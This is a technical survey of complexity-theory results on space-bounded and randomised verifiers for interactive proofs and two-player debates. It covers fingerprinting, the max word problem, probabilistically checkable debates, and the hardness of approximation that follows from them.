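Equal multisets always have equal fingerprints. Different ones can also have equal fingerprints by bad luck. For example, 2, 3, 3, 7 and 2, 3, 7, 7 have the same fingerprint only if r is 2, 3 or 7. In general, the fingerprint of k numbers is the value at r of a polynomial of degree k, and two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than k points. With 1,000 numbers in each list and 2²⁰ choices of r, the test is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Nanjing University's *Fingerprint* (2025) describes a test without coins for polynomials in general, which compares them at one more point than their degree. With that test, the verifier would need about 1,000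 running totals for each list instead of one.

The verifier uses the test to check that a logical formula in clause form is satisfiable:

1. It secretly picks r.
2. The prover goes through the formula clause by clause and gives a value for every variable in the clause. The verifier checks that the clause is true and adds each pair of a variable and its value, coded as a number, to the first fingerprint.
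3. The prover gives the value of every variable once more, in order. The verifier counts how often the variable occurs in the formula and adds the pair to the second fingerprint that many times.
4. The verifier accepts if the fingerprints are equal.

No values of x and y satisfy the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

A cheating prover can still make every clause true by giving x = 1 and y = 1 in the first three clauses and x = 0 and y = 1 in the last. In step 3 it must choose one value of x, say 1. If 2 and 3 stand for x = 0 and x = 1, and 4 and 5 for y = 0 and y = 1, then with p = 101 and r = 10 as before, the first fingerprint is 20 and the second is 68. They would be equal only if r were 3 or 5.

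For a formula with ten million clauses of three variables each, 40 coin flips keep the chance of error below one in 30,000, and the verifier stores only a few numbers of about 40 bits each. The coin flips must stay hidden from the prover, who could otherwise look for a false list with a matching fingerprint.

A log-space checker that reads its certificate only once and flips no coins can verify only languages in NL. With logarithmically many hidden coin flips, it can verify every language in NP. It could also do this by checking one secretly chosen symbol of each configuration, as in the protocol for EXP, but it would then need new coins for every configuration.

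### The max word problem

The fingerprint verifier never sends the prover a message. Finding the best text to send to such a verifier is a problem about multiplying matrices. *The complexity of the max word problem* (Condon, 1991) uses this connection to prove that the matrix problem is hard, without a standard reduction from another NP-complete problem.

The input to the max word problem is a set S of square matrices, two vectors v and w, a threshold c and a number k. The problem is to decide whether some sequence M₁, M₂, …, Mₖ of matrices from S, with repetition allowed, makes the product vM₁M₂…Mₖwᵀ greater than c.

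For example, let S contain these two matrices:

A = (1 1; 0 1), B = (1 0; 1 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Choose v and w so that they pick out the top right entry of the product, and let k = 4. The product AAAA has 4 in that corner, while AABA and ABAA have 5, the largest possible. Trying every sequence is easy here, since there are only 16, but for k = 100 there are about 10³⁰.

The problem is in NP because a sequence with a large enough product is a certificate. The input gives k in unary, so the certificate is about as long as the input. If the input gave k in binary, the sequence could be exponentially long.

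To show that the problem is NP-complete, take any problem in NP and a silent log-space verifier for it, such as the one with fingerprints. Suppose the prover's text has k letters, each a or b. Number the configurations in which the verifier waits for a letter. In the matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that the verifier, having received an a in configuration i, next waits in configuration j. The matrix B is defined the same way for b. There are only polynomially many configurations, so a polynomial-time machine can write out both matrices. The vector v picks out the starting configuration and w the accepting one, which leads only to itself.

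The product vABBAwᵀ is then the probability that the verifier accepts the text abba. The claim is true exactly when the verifier accepts some text with probability above 1/2, so an algorithm for the max word problem with threshold 1/2 would decide the original problem.

The same construction shows that the largest product is hard to approximate. With the fingerprint verifier, the largest product is 1 if the claim is true, and a larger prime or a few repetitions can bring it below 1/1,000 if the claim is false. An algorithm guaranteed to find a sequence whose product is at least 1/1,000 of the largest would find a product of at least 1/1,000 exactly when the claim is true, so it would solve the NP problem. Since the verifier's error can be made smaller than any positive constant, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve any constant factor unless P = NP.

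The result also applies to probabilistic automata that read their input once with constant memory, because each input letter acts on the automaton's states as a matrix. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a given automaton's highest acceptance probability over all strings of length n. Condon notes in her survey that deciding whether such an automaton rejects every string up to a given length is coNP-complete.

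### A fixed number of hidden coins

In *Finite State Verifiers with Constant Randomness*, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2014) proved that verifiers with constant memory and a constant number of coin flips decide exactly the problems in NL. The proof uses machines with several reading heads.

A machine with two heads and constant memory can check whether a string consists of a's followed by equally many b's. One head stays on the first a while the other moves to the first b. Both then move right one letter at a time, and the machine accepts if the first head reaches the first b just as the second reaches the end.

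The verifier has only one head, so the prover reports at every step what both heads of the machine would see. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two, moves its own head in the same way, and rejects if a report about that head is wrong. If the string has 30 a's and 31 b's, the first head reaches the b's one step before the second reaches the end. The prover has to lie about one of the heads to make these events appear to coincide, and the verifier catches the lie with probability 1/2. After ten rounds, the prover goes undetected with probability 1/1,024.

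Juris Hartmanis showed in 1972 that machines with constant memory and several heads, if allowed to guess, solve exactly the problems in NL. The number of heads is fixed for each problem. A head's position on an input of length n is a number up to n, so a few heads can store as much as logarithmic memory. For a machine with eight heads, the prover also reports the correct guess at each step, and the verifier flips three coins to choose a head. The verifier catches a false claim with probability at least 1/8 per round, so 35 rounds and 105 coin flips bring the error below 1%.

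A single hidden coin flip gives the verifier no extra power. It splits the verifier's run into only two cases, each with probability 1/2, so any error would have a probability of at least 1/2. Two flips are enough for two rounds with the two-headed machine, which can recognise strings that no one-headed machine with constant memory can recognise without a prover.

The prover can also try to keep the verifier running forever. In the example, the first head waits while the second walks to the first b. If the verifier has chosen the first head, the prover can report forever that the second head still sees a's. Adding rounds does not prevent this, because it can happen in the first round. The small errors above are therefore guaranteed only under the weak definition, which lets the verifier run forever on false claims.

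Say and Yakaryılmaz also found a version for the strong definition. For the machine with eight heads, the verifier rejects immediately with probability 7/16 and otherwise plays a single round. It accepts true claims with probability 9/16 and rejects false ones with probability at least 65/128, both only a little above one half. They left open whether the verifier could do better for every problem in NL. Gezer and Say (2025) write in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers* that an earlier construction of theirs makes the errors as small as desired for any problem that a machine with several heads solves in linear time.

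Logarithmic memory does not help a verifier with a fixed number of hidden coin flips. A verifier that flips three coins has only eight versions, one for each outcome. A log-space machine that reads a certificate once can run all eight side by side, with the prover's replies to each version written on a separate track of the certificate. The machine rejects if the certificate gives different replies to two versions that have sent the same messages, because a real prover could not tell those versions apart. Otherwise, it accepts if most versions accept.

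### Few public coins

A fixed number of public coins adds nothing. The verifier still decides only regular languages with constant memory and NL with logarithmic memory.

Interactive proofs whose verifier has logarithmic memory and logarithmically many public coins decide a class of problems between NL and LOGCFL. The verifier can decide NL without using its coins. LOGCFL contains the problems that amount to parsing with a context-free grammar, which describes nested structures such as balanced brackets. Condon and Ladner proved the upper bound in *Interactive proof systems with polynomially bounded strategies* (1992), which also studies provers with polynomial-size strategies in general. When the verifier runs in polynomial time, these provers are no stronger than provers who speak once, before the verifier flips any coins.

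Say and Yakaryılmaz stated a theorem that would make the class with logarithmically many public coins equal to NL, but their proof has a gap. It checks the coin sequences one after another, each with its own part of the certificate, and Gezer and Say point out that this lets the prover choose moves using coins it should not have seen yet. For example, a prover that must call a public coin flip in advance should win with probability 1/2, but it can write heads in the part of the certificate for one outcome and tails in the part for the other, and win both times. For constant memory and a fixed number of flips, Gezer and Say instead use an alternating machine that checks the sequences in parallel. Their upper bound is still LOGCFL for logarithmically many flips, which have too many outcomes for a log-space machine to follow in parallel.

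### A few hidden coins and many public ones

With public coins alone, a constant-memory verifier cannot recognise palindromes. With a fixed number of hidden coins instead, it can decide only the problems in NL. Gezer and Say proved that a constant-memory verifier with a fixed number of hidden coins and polynomially many public ones decides exactly the problems in P, in expected polynomial time, if it is allowed a small chance of running forever.

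The construction starts from the log-space public-coin verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues and replaces its memory with extra heads. The prover reports what all the heads see, and the verifier secretly tracks at most one of them. The public coins serve as the coins of the original verifier. To limit endless runs, the verifier usually tracks no head and uses its own head as a clock. It cannot count to n³, so it makes random walks along the input, which take a polynomial number of steps on average, and rejects if the prover has not finished when they end.

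Suppose there are ten heads and the verifier flips ten hidden coins in each round. It tracks each head with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise acts as a clock. To keep the verifier running forever, the prover must lie about at least one head, and it succeeds only if the verifier is tracking one of the other nine. The chance of this is at most 9/1,024, or less than 0.9%.

A prover with a false claim can also try to get through every round. If it reports the heads truthfully, the original verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2. If it lies, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/1,024. Even a prover who knew in advance which public coin flips would lead to rejection, and lied only then, would fail each round with probability at least 1/2,048, so it would get through 10,000 rounds with probability below 1%. The verifier flips 100,000 hidden coins in all, regardless of the input's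 length.

An honest prover can fail if the clock runs out too early. A longer clock makes this rarer, but this verifier, unlike that of Goldwasser and colleagues, still doesn't accept true claims with certainty.

The polynomial time limit has to apply to the average running time. A constant-memory verifier has only O(n) configurations. If it can ever repeat a configuration, it can do so any number of times, so any strict limit would force it to finish in linear time.

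Gezer and Say showed that, even with logarithmic memory, a verifier with a fixed number of hidden coins and unlimited public ones still decides exactly the problems in P. A verifier without hidden coins can imitate it by running one version for each outcome of the hidden coins, all on the same public coins. It checks that the prover gives the same replies to versions the prover cannot tell apart, and chooses one version at random at the end. Since EXP contains problems outside P, log-space verifiers that decide every problem in EXP must hide a number of coins that grows with the input.

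Gezer and Say can make the chance of an endless run as small as they like, but not zero. Nobody knows whether a constant-memory verifier that always halts, in expected polynomial time, can decide every problem in P, even if it can hide all its coin flips. Dwork and Stockmeyer showed that such verifiers can recognise every context-free language.

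## Small-memory judges that read a two-sided debate once

Log-space verifiers that flip no coins and read a debate once can decide exactly the problems in P. Log-space verifiers that read the debate once but may flip about log n coins and keep them hidden can decide every problem in PSPACE. Demirci and colleagues proved this in 2014, together with results on verifiers with less memory and on debates in which the refuter hides messages from the prover.

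### The silent verifier

In an interactive proof, the verifier's questions can reveal some of its coin flips. In these debates the verifier sends no messages, so the players learn nothing about its coin flips, and their two strategies determine the whole debate before the verifier flips any coins.

The refuter has a public and a private alphabet, and the prover sees a blank in place of each private symbol. A complete-information debate has only public symbols, a zero-information debate has only private ones, and a partial-information debate allows both. If two debates look the same to the prover so far, it must write the same next symbol in both. In a zero-information debate, the prover therefore has to fix its whole text in advance.

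The table shows what the verifier can decide. Under strong error, running forever on a false claim counts as a mistake. E is the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n), and NSPACE(n) is the class of problems that a guessing machine can solve with memory proportional to the input length. A problem is in Σ₂ᴾ if it asks whether there is a short text that no short reply refutes.

| Memory | Time limit | Hidden coins | Prover sees everything | Prover sees part | Prover sees nothing | Error |
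|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | none | regular languages | E | NSPACE(n) | none |
| Constant | none | a fixed number | P | EXP | PSPACE | strong; as small as desired for P, a little below 1/2 for the others |
| Constant | none | unlimited | at least P | at least EXP | at least PSPACE | strong, as small as desired |
| Logarithmic | none | none or a fixed number | P | EXP | PSPACE | none needed |
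| Logarithmic | polynomial | none or a fixed number | P | PSPACE | at most Σ₂ᴾ | none without coins, otherwise as small as desired |
| Logarithmic | polynomial | logarithmically many | PSPACE | PSPACE | at most Σ₂ᴾ | as small as desired |
| Unlimited | polynomial | none | PSPACE | PSPACE | Σ₂ᴾ | none |

An earlier version, *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012), gave PSPACE for the last entry in the "sees nothing" column. The 2014 paper replaced it with Σ₂ᴾ, which fits a debate where one player writes a fixed text and the other replies to it.

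### Constant memory and a fixed number of coins

A complete-information debate does not help a constant-memory verifier without coins, but with a fixed number of hidden coins the verifier can decide every problem in P. The players simulate an alternating machine with constant memory and several reading heads. King proved in 1988 that such machines solve exactly the problems in P. As in the one-prover protocol of Say and Yakaryılmaz, the prover reports what each head reads, and the verifier secretly follows one of the heads. The prover chooses the machine's existential steps, and the refuter chooses the universal ones.

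Suppose the machine has four heads, so two coin flips select one. If the claim is false, the refuter can keep the machine from accepting as long as the prover's reports are true. The prover must therefore lie about at least one head to reach an accepting state, and the verifier is following that head with probability at least 1/4. A prover who lies in each of 17 rounds escapes detection with probability at most (3/4)¹⁷, about 0.75%. The verifier flips 34 coins over the 17 rounds, regardless of input length, and an honest prover always passes.

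The 0.75% bound covers only false acceptance. As in the one-prover protocol, a prover whose lie goes unnoticed can make the first round last forever. Here this can happen with probability up to 3/4, and adding rounds does not prevent it. For strong error, Demirci and colleagues use a single round and three more coins. The verifier rejects at once on three of the eight outcomes of those coins and otherwise plays the round. It accepts a true claim with probability 5/8 and rejects a false one with probability at least 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/4 = 17/32.

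*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) solved this problem by letting the refuter concede a round. The refuter can work out what every head sees, so it concedes as soon as the prover makes a false report. The verifier then checks the head it is following. It rejects if the report about that head was false, and otherwise starts the next round with fresh coins. Every round now ends, and the prover risks being caught in each one, so 17 rounds bring the strong error below 1%. If the prover is honest, a refuter who concedes for no reason only helps the prover.

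This requires a machine that always halts. Gezer guarantees this by doubling the number of heads and using the new ones to count steps. A four-headed machine that might run forever becomes an eight-headed one, which needs 35 rounds and 105 coins for the same error. The debate takes polynomial time if the truthful player follows its strategy. If the prover lies and the refuter fails to concede, the verifier can still run forever. Gezer leaves open whether some version of the protocol always halts.

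### Why a fixed number of coins stays at P

A verifier with logarithmic memory and a fixed number of coins can decide only languages in P. The argument is like the one for a single prover, but it uses an alternating log-space machine. If the verifier flips three coins, for example, the machine simulates eight copies of it in parallel, one for each outcome. The machine's existential player chooses the prover's symbols, its universal player chooses the refuter's, and every copy reads all of these symbols. The machine accepts when more than half of the copies have accepted.

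The players in this simulation have no unfair advantage, because the eight configurations depend only on the input and the debate so far, which both players of the original debate also know. Alternating log-space machines decide only problems in P, so the verifier cannot decide any problem outside P.

Removing the time limit changes nothing. If one version has at most n^c configurations, the eight together have at most n^(8c), so the verifier can still count turns and reject any debate that lasts more than n^(8c) turns.

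With r coins there are 2^r versions and up to n^(c·2^r) combined configurations, which is polynomial in n when r is fixed. When r = log₂ n, the bound becomes n^(cn), which is exponential, and the alternating machine would have to store the configurations of n versions at once. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 coins give about a million versions.

### Logarithmically many coins give PSPACE

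A log-space verifier with logarithmically many hidden coins can decide the PSPACE-complete game in which a prover and a refuter take turns setting the variables of a formula. The game fixes the order of the moves, but the verifier needs the values in a different order to check the clauses, and it cannot store or reread them. Demirci and colleagues have the players write everything twice, once in each order, and use fingerprints to check that the two copies match.

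Take again the formula

there is an x such that for all y there is a z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The prover sets x and z, and the refuter sets y. The debate has two passes:

| Pass | Prover writes | Refuter writes |
|---|---|---|
| First, by variable | x in clause 1 is 1 | |
| | | y in clauses 1, 2 and 3 is 1, 1, 1 |
| | z in clauses 2 and 3 is 0, 0 | |
| Second, by clause | x in clause 1 is 1 | y in clause 1 is 1 |
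| | z in clause 2 is 0 | y in clause 2 is 1 |
| | z in clause 3 is 0 | y in clause 3 is 1 |

A player with nothing to say writes dummy symbols, so the players still alternate. The verifier works as follows:

1. Before the debate, it secretly picks a random number r for the fingerprints.
2. During the first pass, it checks that each player gives the same value for every occurrence of a variable. A player who does not loses immediately. The verifier has to remember only the value of the current variable.
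3. During the second pass, it checks whether each clause is true. This takes one bit for the current clause and another to record whether any clause has failed.
4. Throughout, it updates four fingerprints, one for each player in each pass.
5. At the end, if every clause was true, it compares the prover's two fingerprints, and if some clause was false, the refuter's. If they are equal, the result of the second pass stands. If not, the player it checked loses.

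The truthful player writes the same entries in both passes, so its fingerprints always match. If the claim is true and the prover plays well, the values from the first pass make the formula true. The second pass can then come out false only if the refuter changed an entry, and comparing the refuter's fingerprints will almost certainly reveal the change. The same argument applies with the roles swapped when the claim is false. The verifier needs to check only the player who wins on the second pass, because only that player could have gained by cheating.

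Now suppose the prover must choose both x and z before the refuter chooses y, which makes the claim false. The prover writes x = 1 and z = 0 in the first pass, and the refuter replies y = 0, so (y or z) is false. In the second pass, the prover writes z = 1 in both clauses, and all three clauses are true.

The verifier therefore compares the prover's fingerprints. Let 3 stand for "x in clause 1 is 1", let 4 and 5 stand for z = 0 and z = 1 in clause 2, and let 6 and 7 stand for the same values in clause 3. With r = 10 and arithmetic modulo 101, the first fingerprint is (10 − 3)(10 − 4)(10 − 6) = 7 × 6 × 4, which leaves 67, and the second is (10 − 3)(10 − 5)(10 − 7) = 7 × 5 × 3, which leaves 4. The fingerprints differ, so the prover loses. They would have matched only if r had been 3 or 56, and the prover could not know r.

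The fingerprints need no more hidden coins than they do in the one-prover protocol for NP, so 40 are enough for a formula with ten million clauses. The verifier stores four fingerprints and a few counters and runs in polynomial time.

Every problem in PSPACE translates into the formula game, so the verifier can decide all of PSPACE. It cannot decide more, because a polynomial-space machine can explore every possible debate of polynomial length and count the coin outcomes on which the verifier accepts. A log-space referee without coins can decide the same class if it can reread the debate. The verifier here uses the players' second pass and a few hidden coins instead of rereading.

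The 2012 version needed polynomially many coins and left the logarithmic case open. In its protocol, the refuter writes out the configurations of an alternating machine, and in each run the verifier secretly picks one position to check in every configuration. With 1,000-symbol configurations and 1,000-step runs, getting the error below 1% takes 5,000 runs of ten coins each, or 50,000 coins. The 2014 paper kept this protocol for larger memory and time limits. With polynomial memory and exponential time, the verifier decides exactly the problems solvable with exponential memory.

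With public coins, a log-space verifier that hears both players decides only the problems in P, by the game algorithm of November 2026. A few quantum bits can make up for the lack of secrecy. *Debates with small transparent quantum verifiers* (Yakaryılmaz, Say and Demirci, 2014) gives a constant-memory verifier two quantum bits and lets the players see all its measurement results. This verifier can decide every decidable problem. Both players recite the same long computation, and when their versions first differ, the verifier picks one player at random and checks that player's version. It encodes successive configurations in its quantum state and subtracts one from the other, so a mismatch gives some chance of rejection.

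### Messages that the prover cannot see

Hiding the refuter's messages can replace hidden coins. In the one-prover protocol for EXP, the prover lists the successive configurations of a machine with polynomial memory, and the verifier checks a secretly chosen place in each one. In a debate, the refuter can instead mark a place with a symbol that the prover does not see. The verifier remembers the symbols around the mark, counts ahead to the same place in the next configuration and checks that the machine's rules were followed there. If the prover breaks a rule anywhere, the refuter can choose a mark that exposes the error, so the verifier needs no coins.

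If the prover could see the mark, it would write that place correctly and put its error elsewhere. With hidden marks, the verifier decides all of PSPACE. It decides all of EXP when the prover recites the run of an alternating machine with polynomial memory and the refuter also chooses the universal steps. The refuter announces those choices publicly, because the prover has to respond to them, but keeps its marks private.

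These two classes are also the limit for a log-space verifier without coins. *Universal games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1979) introduced alternating machines in which one player has private memory, and *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) characterised what they can decide. With memory s, they decide the problems solvable in time doubly exponential in s, compared with singly exponential time when both players see everything. In blindfold games such as Battleship and Mastermind, where the refuter can't change anything the prover sees, they decide the problems solvable in memory exponential in s.

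The increase occurs because the prover does not know the current configuration, only which configurations are possible. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, describe how to turn such a game into one where everything is visible, by making each position a set of possible configurations. If the verifier has 1,000 configurations, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets. For a log-space verifier, the new game has exponential size, and an algorithm can solve it in exponential time. If the prover sees nothing, only its own text affects the set, so a machine can guess that text symbol by symbol and store just the current set. This takes 1,000 bits in the example and polynomial memory for a log-space verifier. The method does not extend to all games with more players, because a team of two players who see different things can make the outcome undecidable,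 even with constant memory.

The same reasoning explains the first row of the table, which comes from Peterson and Reif's *Multiple-person alternation* (1979). A constant-memory verifier's configuration includes the position of its head on the input, and the refuter's private symbols can move the head without the prover knowing its position. The set of possible positions and states takes about n bits to describe, so the game gives NSPACE(n) when the prover sees nothing and E when it sees part of the refuter's messages.

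Under a polynomial time limit, the refuter's hidden messages can still replace the verifier's coins. Demirci and colleagues start from a one-prover protocol for PSPACE in which a log-space verifier with private coins always accepts an honest proof. In the debate, the refuter privately supplies the coin flips and publicly writes the questions the verifier would have asked, losing if it writes a wrong one. An honest prover wins whatever flips the refuter chooses, and a false claim fails for at least one choice of flips.

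Hidden messages do not let a polynomial-time verifier decide any language outside PSPACE, even if the verifier can flip coins. The players can hold the same debate publicly by writing a marker in place of each private symbol and filling in the symbols after the prover has finished.

### Marking errors with constant memory

When the verifier has constant memory and a fixed number of coins, a prover that has not seen the refuter's choices cannot report what the heads read. The refuter reports it instead, and the verifier accepts if it catches the refuter lying. This reverses the earlier probabilities for four heads, so the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 17/32 and rejects a false one with probability 5/8. Gezer's concessions do not carry over directly, because the prover cannot tell when the refuter has lied.

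With unlimited coins, Demirci and colleagues can make the strong error as small as desired. The refuter again marks an error in the prover's recitation, but a verifier with constant memory cannot count ahead to the matching place, so the refuter marks a place in one configuration and the corresponding place in the next. A lying refuter can mark two places that do not correspond, making a correct recitation look wrong.

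The verifier tests the marks with a variant of Freivalds's test for equal blocks, which needs no counter. Let j and k be the positions of the two marks within their configurations. The verifier flips one group of 40j + 10 coins, another of 40k + 10 coins, and a third of 20(j + k) coins.

- If either of the first two groups is all heads, the verifier accepts, as if the refuter had lied about the positions.
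- Otherwise, if the third group is all heads, it checks the marked symbols. It rejects if they break the machine's rules and accepts if they do not.
- Otherwise, it forgets the marks and reads on.

If both marks are at position 3, the first two groups have 130 coins each and the third has 120, so the verifier is about 512 times as likely to check the symbols as to accept without checking them. If the marks are at positions 3 and 4, the groups have 130, 170 and 140 coins, and the verifier is about 1,000 times as likely to accept as to check the wrong symbols. Most runs reach neither outcome, so the players continue until a run reaches one.

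A prover can also try to write a configuration that never ends. The refuter marks where the configuration begins. For every n symbols the verifier then reads, where n is the input length, it flips a batch of coins, with the batch size proportional to n. It rejects if a whole batch comes up heads before the configuration ends. An honest configuration has polynomial length, so it almost always ends before this happens.

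The refuter has to place its first mark before the prover writes the error. It can do this because the prover sees nothing, so the prover's text is fixed and some refuter strategy marks that text correctly.

The protocol takes expected time exponential in the memory of the machine that the prover simulates, so it is fast when that memory is small. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2012) uses this to show that every problem in P has a partial-information debate that a constant-memory verifier can check in polynomial expected time.

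Feige and Shamir showed in 1989 that a constant-memory verifier can decide every problem that any algorithm can decide by questioning a prover and a refuter, when neither sees the other's exchanges with the verifier. Demirci and colleagues proved that this still holds if the refuter sees everything the prover writes, as long as the prover sees none of the refuter's messages.

### The quantified max word problem

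In the max word problem, one player chooses a sequence of matrices to make an entry of their product large. In the quantified version, a prover and a refuter take turns choosing matrices, each from its own set, and the problem is to decide whether the prover can force vM₁M₂…Mₖwᵀ to exceed the threshold c.

Suppose that both players choose from

A = (1 1; 0 1), B = (1 0; 1 1),

that the prover moves first in a game of four turns, and that v and w pick out the top right entry. Alone, the prover could reach 5. Against a refuter, the best it can do is 3. It starts with A, because starting with B would let the refuter hold the result to 1. Whatever the refuter replies, the prover then plays A, which brings the entry to 3, and the refuter plays B, which leaves it unchanged.

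Every debate with a log-space, polynomial-time verifier translates into such a game, just as a silent verifier with one prover translates into the max word problem. Since these verifiers decide all of PSPACE, the quantified max word problem is PSPACE-hard. A machine can also solve it in polynomial space by going through all the moves one branch at a time, so it is PSPACE-complete.

Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a factor of n^c, for any fixed c, the value that the prover can force. As with the original problem, the reason is the gap between yes and no inputs. Here, repeating the debate polynomially many times makes the verifier's error exponentially small. Demirci and colleagues use an error of 1/(2n^c) in their calculation, which is too large to keep the estimates for yes and no inputs apart, but the exponentially small error repairs the proof.

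## Judges that read only a few symbols of a debate

A log-space verifier that reads a debate once sees every symbol but can remember almost none of them. Another kind of verifier has polynomial time and plenty of memory but may read only a few symbols, chosen from anywhere in the transcript. If the players use the right format, this verifier can still decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is.

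### Probabilistically checkable debates

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) introduces the idea with a busy voter who catches a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates and wants to know who won. A prover and a refuter write out the whole debate before the verifier flips any coins. The input and the coins determine which bits the verifier reads. If the claim is true, the prover can make the verifier accept on every outcome of the coins. If it is false, the refuter can keep the chance of acceptance at or below 1/2, and the verifier can lower that by checking the same transcript again with new coins.

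| Coins | What the verifier reads | Problems it decides |
|---|---|---|
| none | the whole debate | PSPACE |
| none | a fixed number of rounds | the polynomial hierarchy |
| none | a fixed number of bits | P |
| O(log n) | a fixed number of bits | PSPACE |
| O(log n) | a fixed number of bits of a proof by the prover alone | NP |

The polynomial hierarchy is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle with a debate of a fixed number of possibly long rounds. The last row is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Arora and colleagues proved in 1992. If the verifier has no coins, the players know in advance which bits will count, so the debate reduces to a game on those few bits that a polynomial-time machine can solve.

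PSPACE is also an upper limit, for the same reason as with log-space verifiers that hear a debate once.

### Four rounds out of twenty thousand

The proof that these verifiers can decide everything in PSPACE starts with the game in which a prover and a refuter take turns setting the variables of a formula. With 100 variables, the game takes 100 rounds, and a verifier that reads four rounds sees only four choices. Each player could end with a summary of the whole game, but if the summaries disagree, the verifier cannot tell who is lying.

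Condon and colleagues therefore have each player write a growing part of its strategy in every round. That part is a tree. It contains the player's answers to all the lines of play that the opponent has tried so far. Take the formula from earlier sections:

there is an x such that for all y there is a z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The prover writes x = 1, the refuter adds y = 1, and the prover adds z = 0. If the refuter then pretends to have played y = 0 all along, the prover answers with a tree of two branches, one with y = 1 and z = 0, the other with y = 0 and z = 1. An honest player never has to withdraw anything. But the refuter's tree may contain only one choice for y after x = 1, so a refuter who changes that choice leaves earlier trees that are not part of its last one.

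The verifier works as follows:

1. It reads the last tree of each player. If the two trees share a complete line of play, the value of the formula on that line decides the debate.
2. If they do not, somebody has been stalling. The verifier picks one of the prover's earlier rounds at random and reads it together with the refuter's round just before it. If the prover's tree is not part of its last tree, the prover loses. If the prover passes but the refuter's tree is not part of its last tree, the refuter loses.
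3. If both trees pass, the verifier finds the longest line that they share. If it ends with a move by the refuter, the prover has taken up the refuter's latest challenge, and the verifier accepts. If it ends with a move by the prover, the prover has ignored the refuter's reply, and the verifier rejects.

A player also loses if its tree breaks the format.

An honest prover with a true claim always wins. If the claim is false and the refuter is honest, any complete shared line makes the formula false, so the prover must keep the line in the final two trees incomplete. Each round in which the prover would pass the check adds at least one move to that line. With 100 variables, an incomplete line has at most 99 moves, so the prover can pass in at most 99 rounds. If the debate lasts 20,003 rounds, the verifier chooses among 10,000 rounds, and the prover passes the check with probability below 1%.

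The trees stay small because a player adds at most one branch per round, or about 10,000 in the whole debate.

### From rounds to bits

Each of those rounds may still be a million bits long. The PCP theorem can reduce the reading to a few bits if the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different messages differ in many places. One such code lists the parity of every subset of the message's bits. It turns 100 and 101 into 00001111 and 01011010, which differ in half their places. Because the encoding is exponentially longer than the message, Condon and colleagues apply it only to short pieces, after encoding the whole move as the values of a low-degree polynomial.

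After the last round, the prover writes one more message. For each outcome of the old verifier's coin flips, the message contains a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) that the old verifier would have accepted the encoded moves. The new verifier picks one outcome and checks a few bits of the proof for that outcome.

A refuter could sabotage this by writing a string that does not encode any move, since the prover could then prove nothing about the move. So the prover may instead prove that the string is a bad encoding, meaning it differs from every code word in more than 1/12 of its places. This has an easily checked proof because a fast decoding algorithm exists.

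The PCP theorem requires the prover's statements to be about properly encoded strings, but the refuter's string may not be properly encoded. So the prover encodes the refuter's string again, symbol for symbol, and adds, for each bit, a short proof that the copy matches the original. The verifier tests the match at one random place in each refuter move it needs.

These tests also stop a prover with a false claim from misrepresenting an honest refuter. To win, the prover must pretend that the refuter encoded a different move, or none. Any string that would support this differs from the refuter's actual string in more than 1/12 of the places. A random place therefore reveals the difference with probability at least 1/12, and the false proof for that place then fails at least half the time. If the old verifier rejects on at least half its coin outcomes, the new one rejects with probability at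 least 1/48, and 33 checks bring the chance of wrongly accepting below 1/2.

The repetition in this construction makes the transcripts very long. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, shortens them. If a circuit with s gates can referee the ordinary debate, the new transcript has about s bits, up to a power of log s, and the verifier flips only slightly more than log₂ s coins. The players write in an interactive code, which lets two parties recover a conversation even when a fixed fraction of its symbols is wrong. When a claim is false, the refuter can then keep the transcript far from every transcript that would win for the prover, so the verifier can detect the difference with a few random checks. The number of coins probably can't be reduced much further, because a verifier that needed only 0.9 log₂ s coins would give an algorithm for quantified formulas far faster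 than any now known.

### Why close estimates are as hard as exact answers

Suppose that the prover in the formula game wants as many clauses as possible to be true, and the refuter wants as few as possible. Condon and colleagues use the result about verifiers to prove that it is PSPACE-hard even to compute a sufficiently close estimate of the number of clauses the prover can guarantee.

Take any problem in PSPACE and a verifier for it that flips 20 coins and reads ten bits of the debate. Now build a formula:

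1. Each bit of the debate becomes a variable. The players set the variables in the order in which they would have written the bits.
2. Each of the 2²⁰ coin outcomes becomes a group of clauses about the ten bits that the verifier would read. There are 1,024 ways to fill in those bits, and for each one that makes the verifier reject, the group has a clause that rules it out. If the verifier rejects when all ten bits are 1, for example, the clause requires at least one of them to be 0.
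3. These clauses have ten entries each, and the formula may have only three per clause. So (a or b or c or d), for example, becomes (a or b or e) and (not e or c or d), where e is a new variable that the prover sets at the end. A clause with ten entries becomes eight clauses with three.

A group then has at most 8,192 clauses, and smaller groups can be padded to that size.

If the answer to the original problem is yes, the prover plays its winning strategy, so the verifier would accept on every coin outcome and every clause is true. If the answer is no, the refuter can make the verifier reject on at least half of the outcomes. At least half of the groups then contain a false clause, so at least one clause in 16,384 is false. An algorithm that always estimated the number of true clauses the prover can guarantee to within one part in 40,000 would therefore distinguish the two cases.

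The gap is tiny, but it does not shrink as the input grows. The problem is PSPACE-hard to approximate within some constant factors but easy within others. If every clause contains at least one of the prover's variables, a method of David Johnson's sets those variables so that at least half of the clauses are true, whatever the refuter does. Hans Bodlaender showed that some fixed factor can also be achieved for formulas in general.

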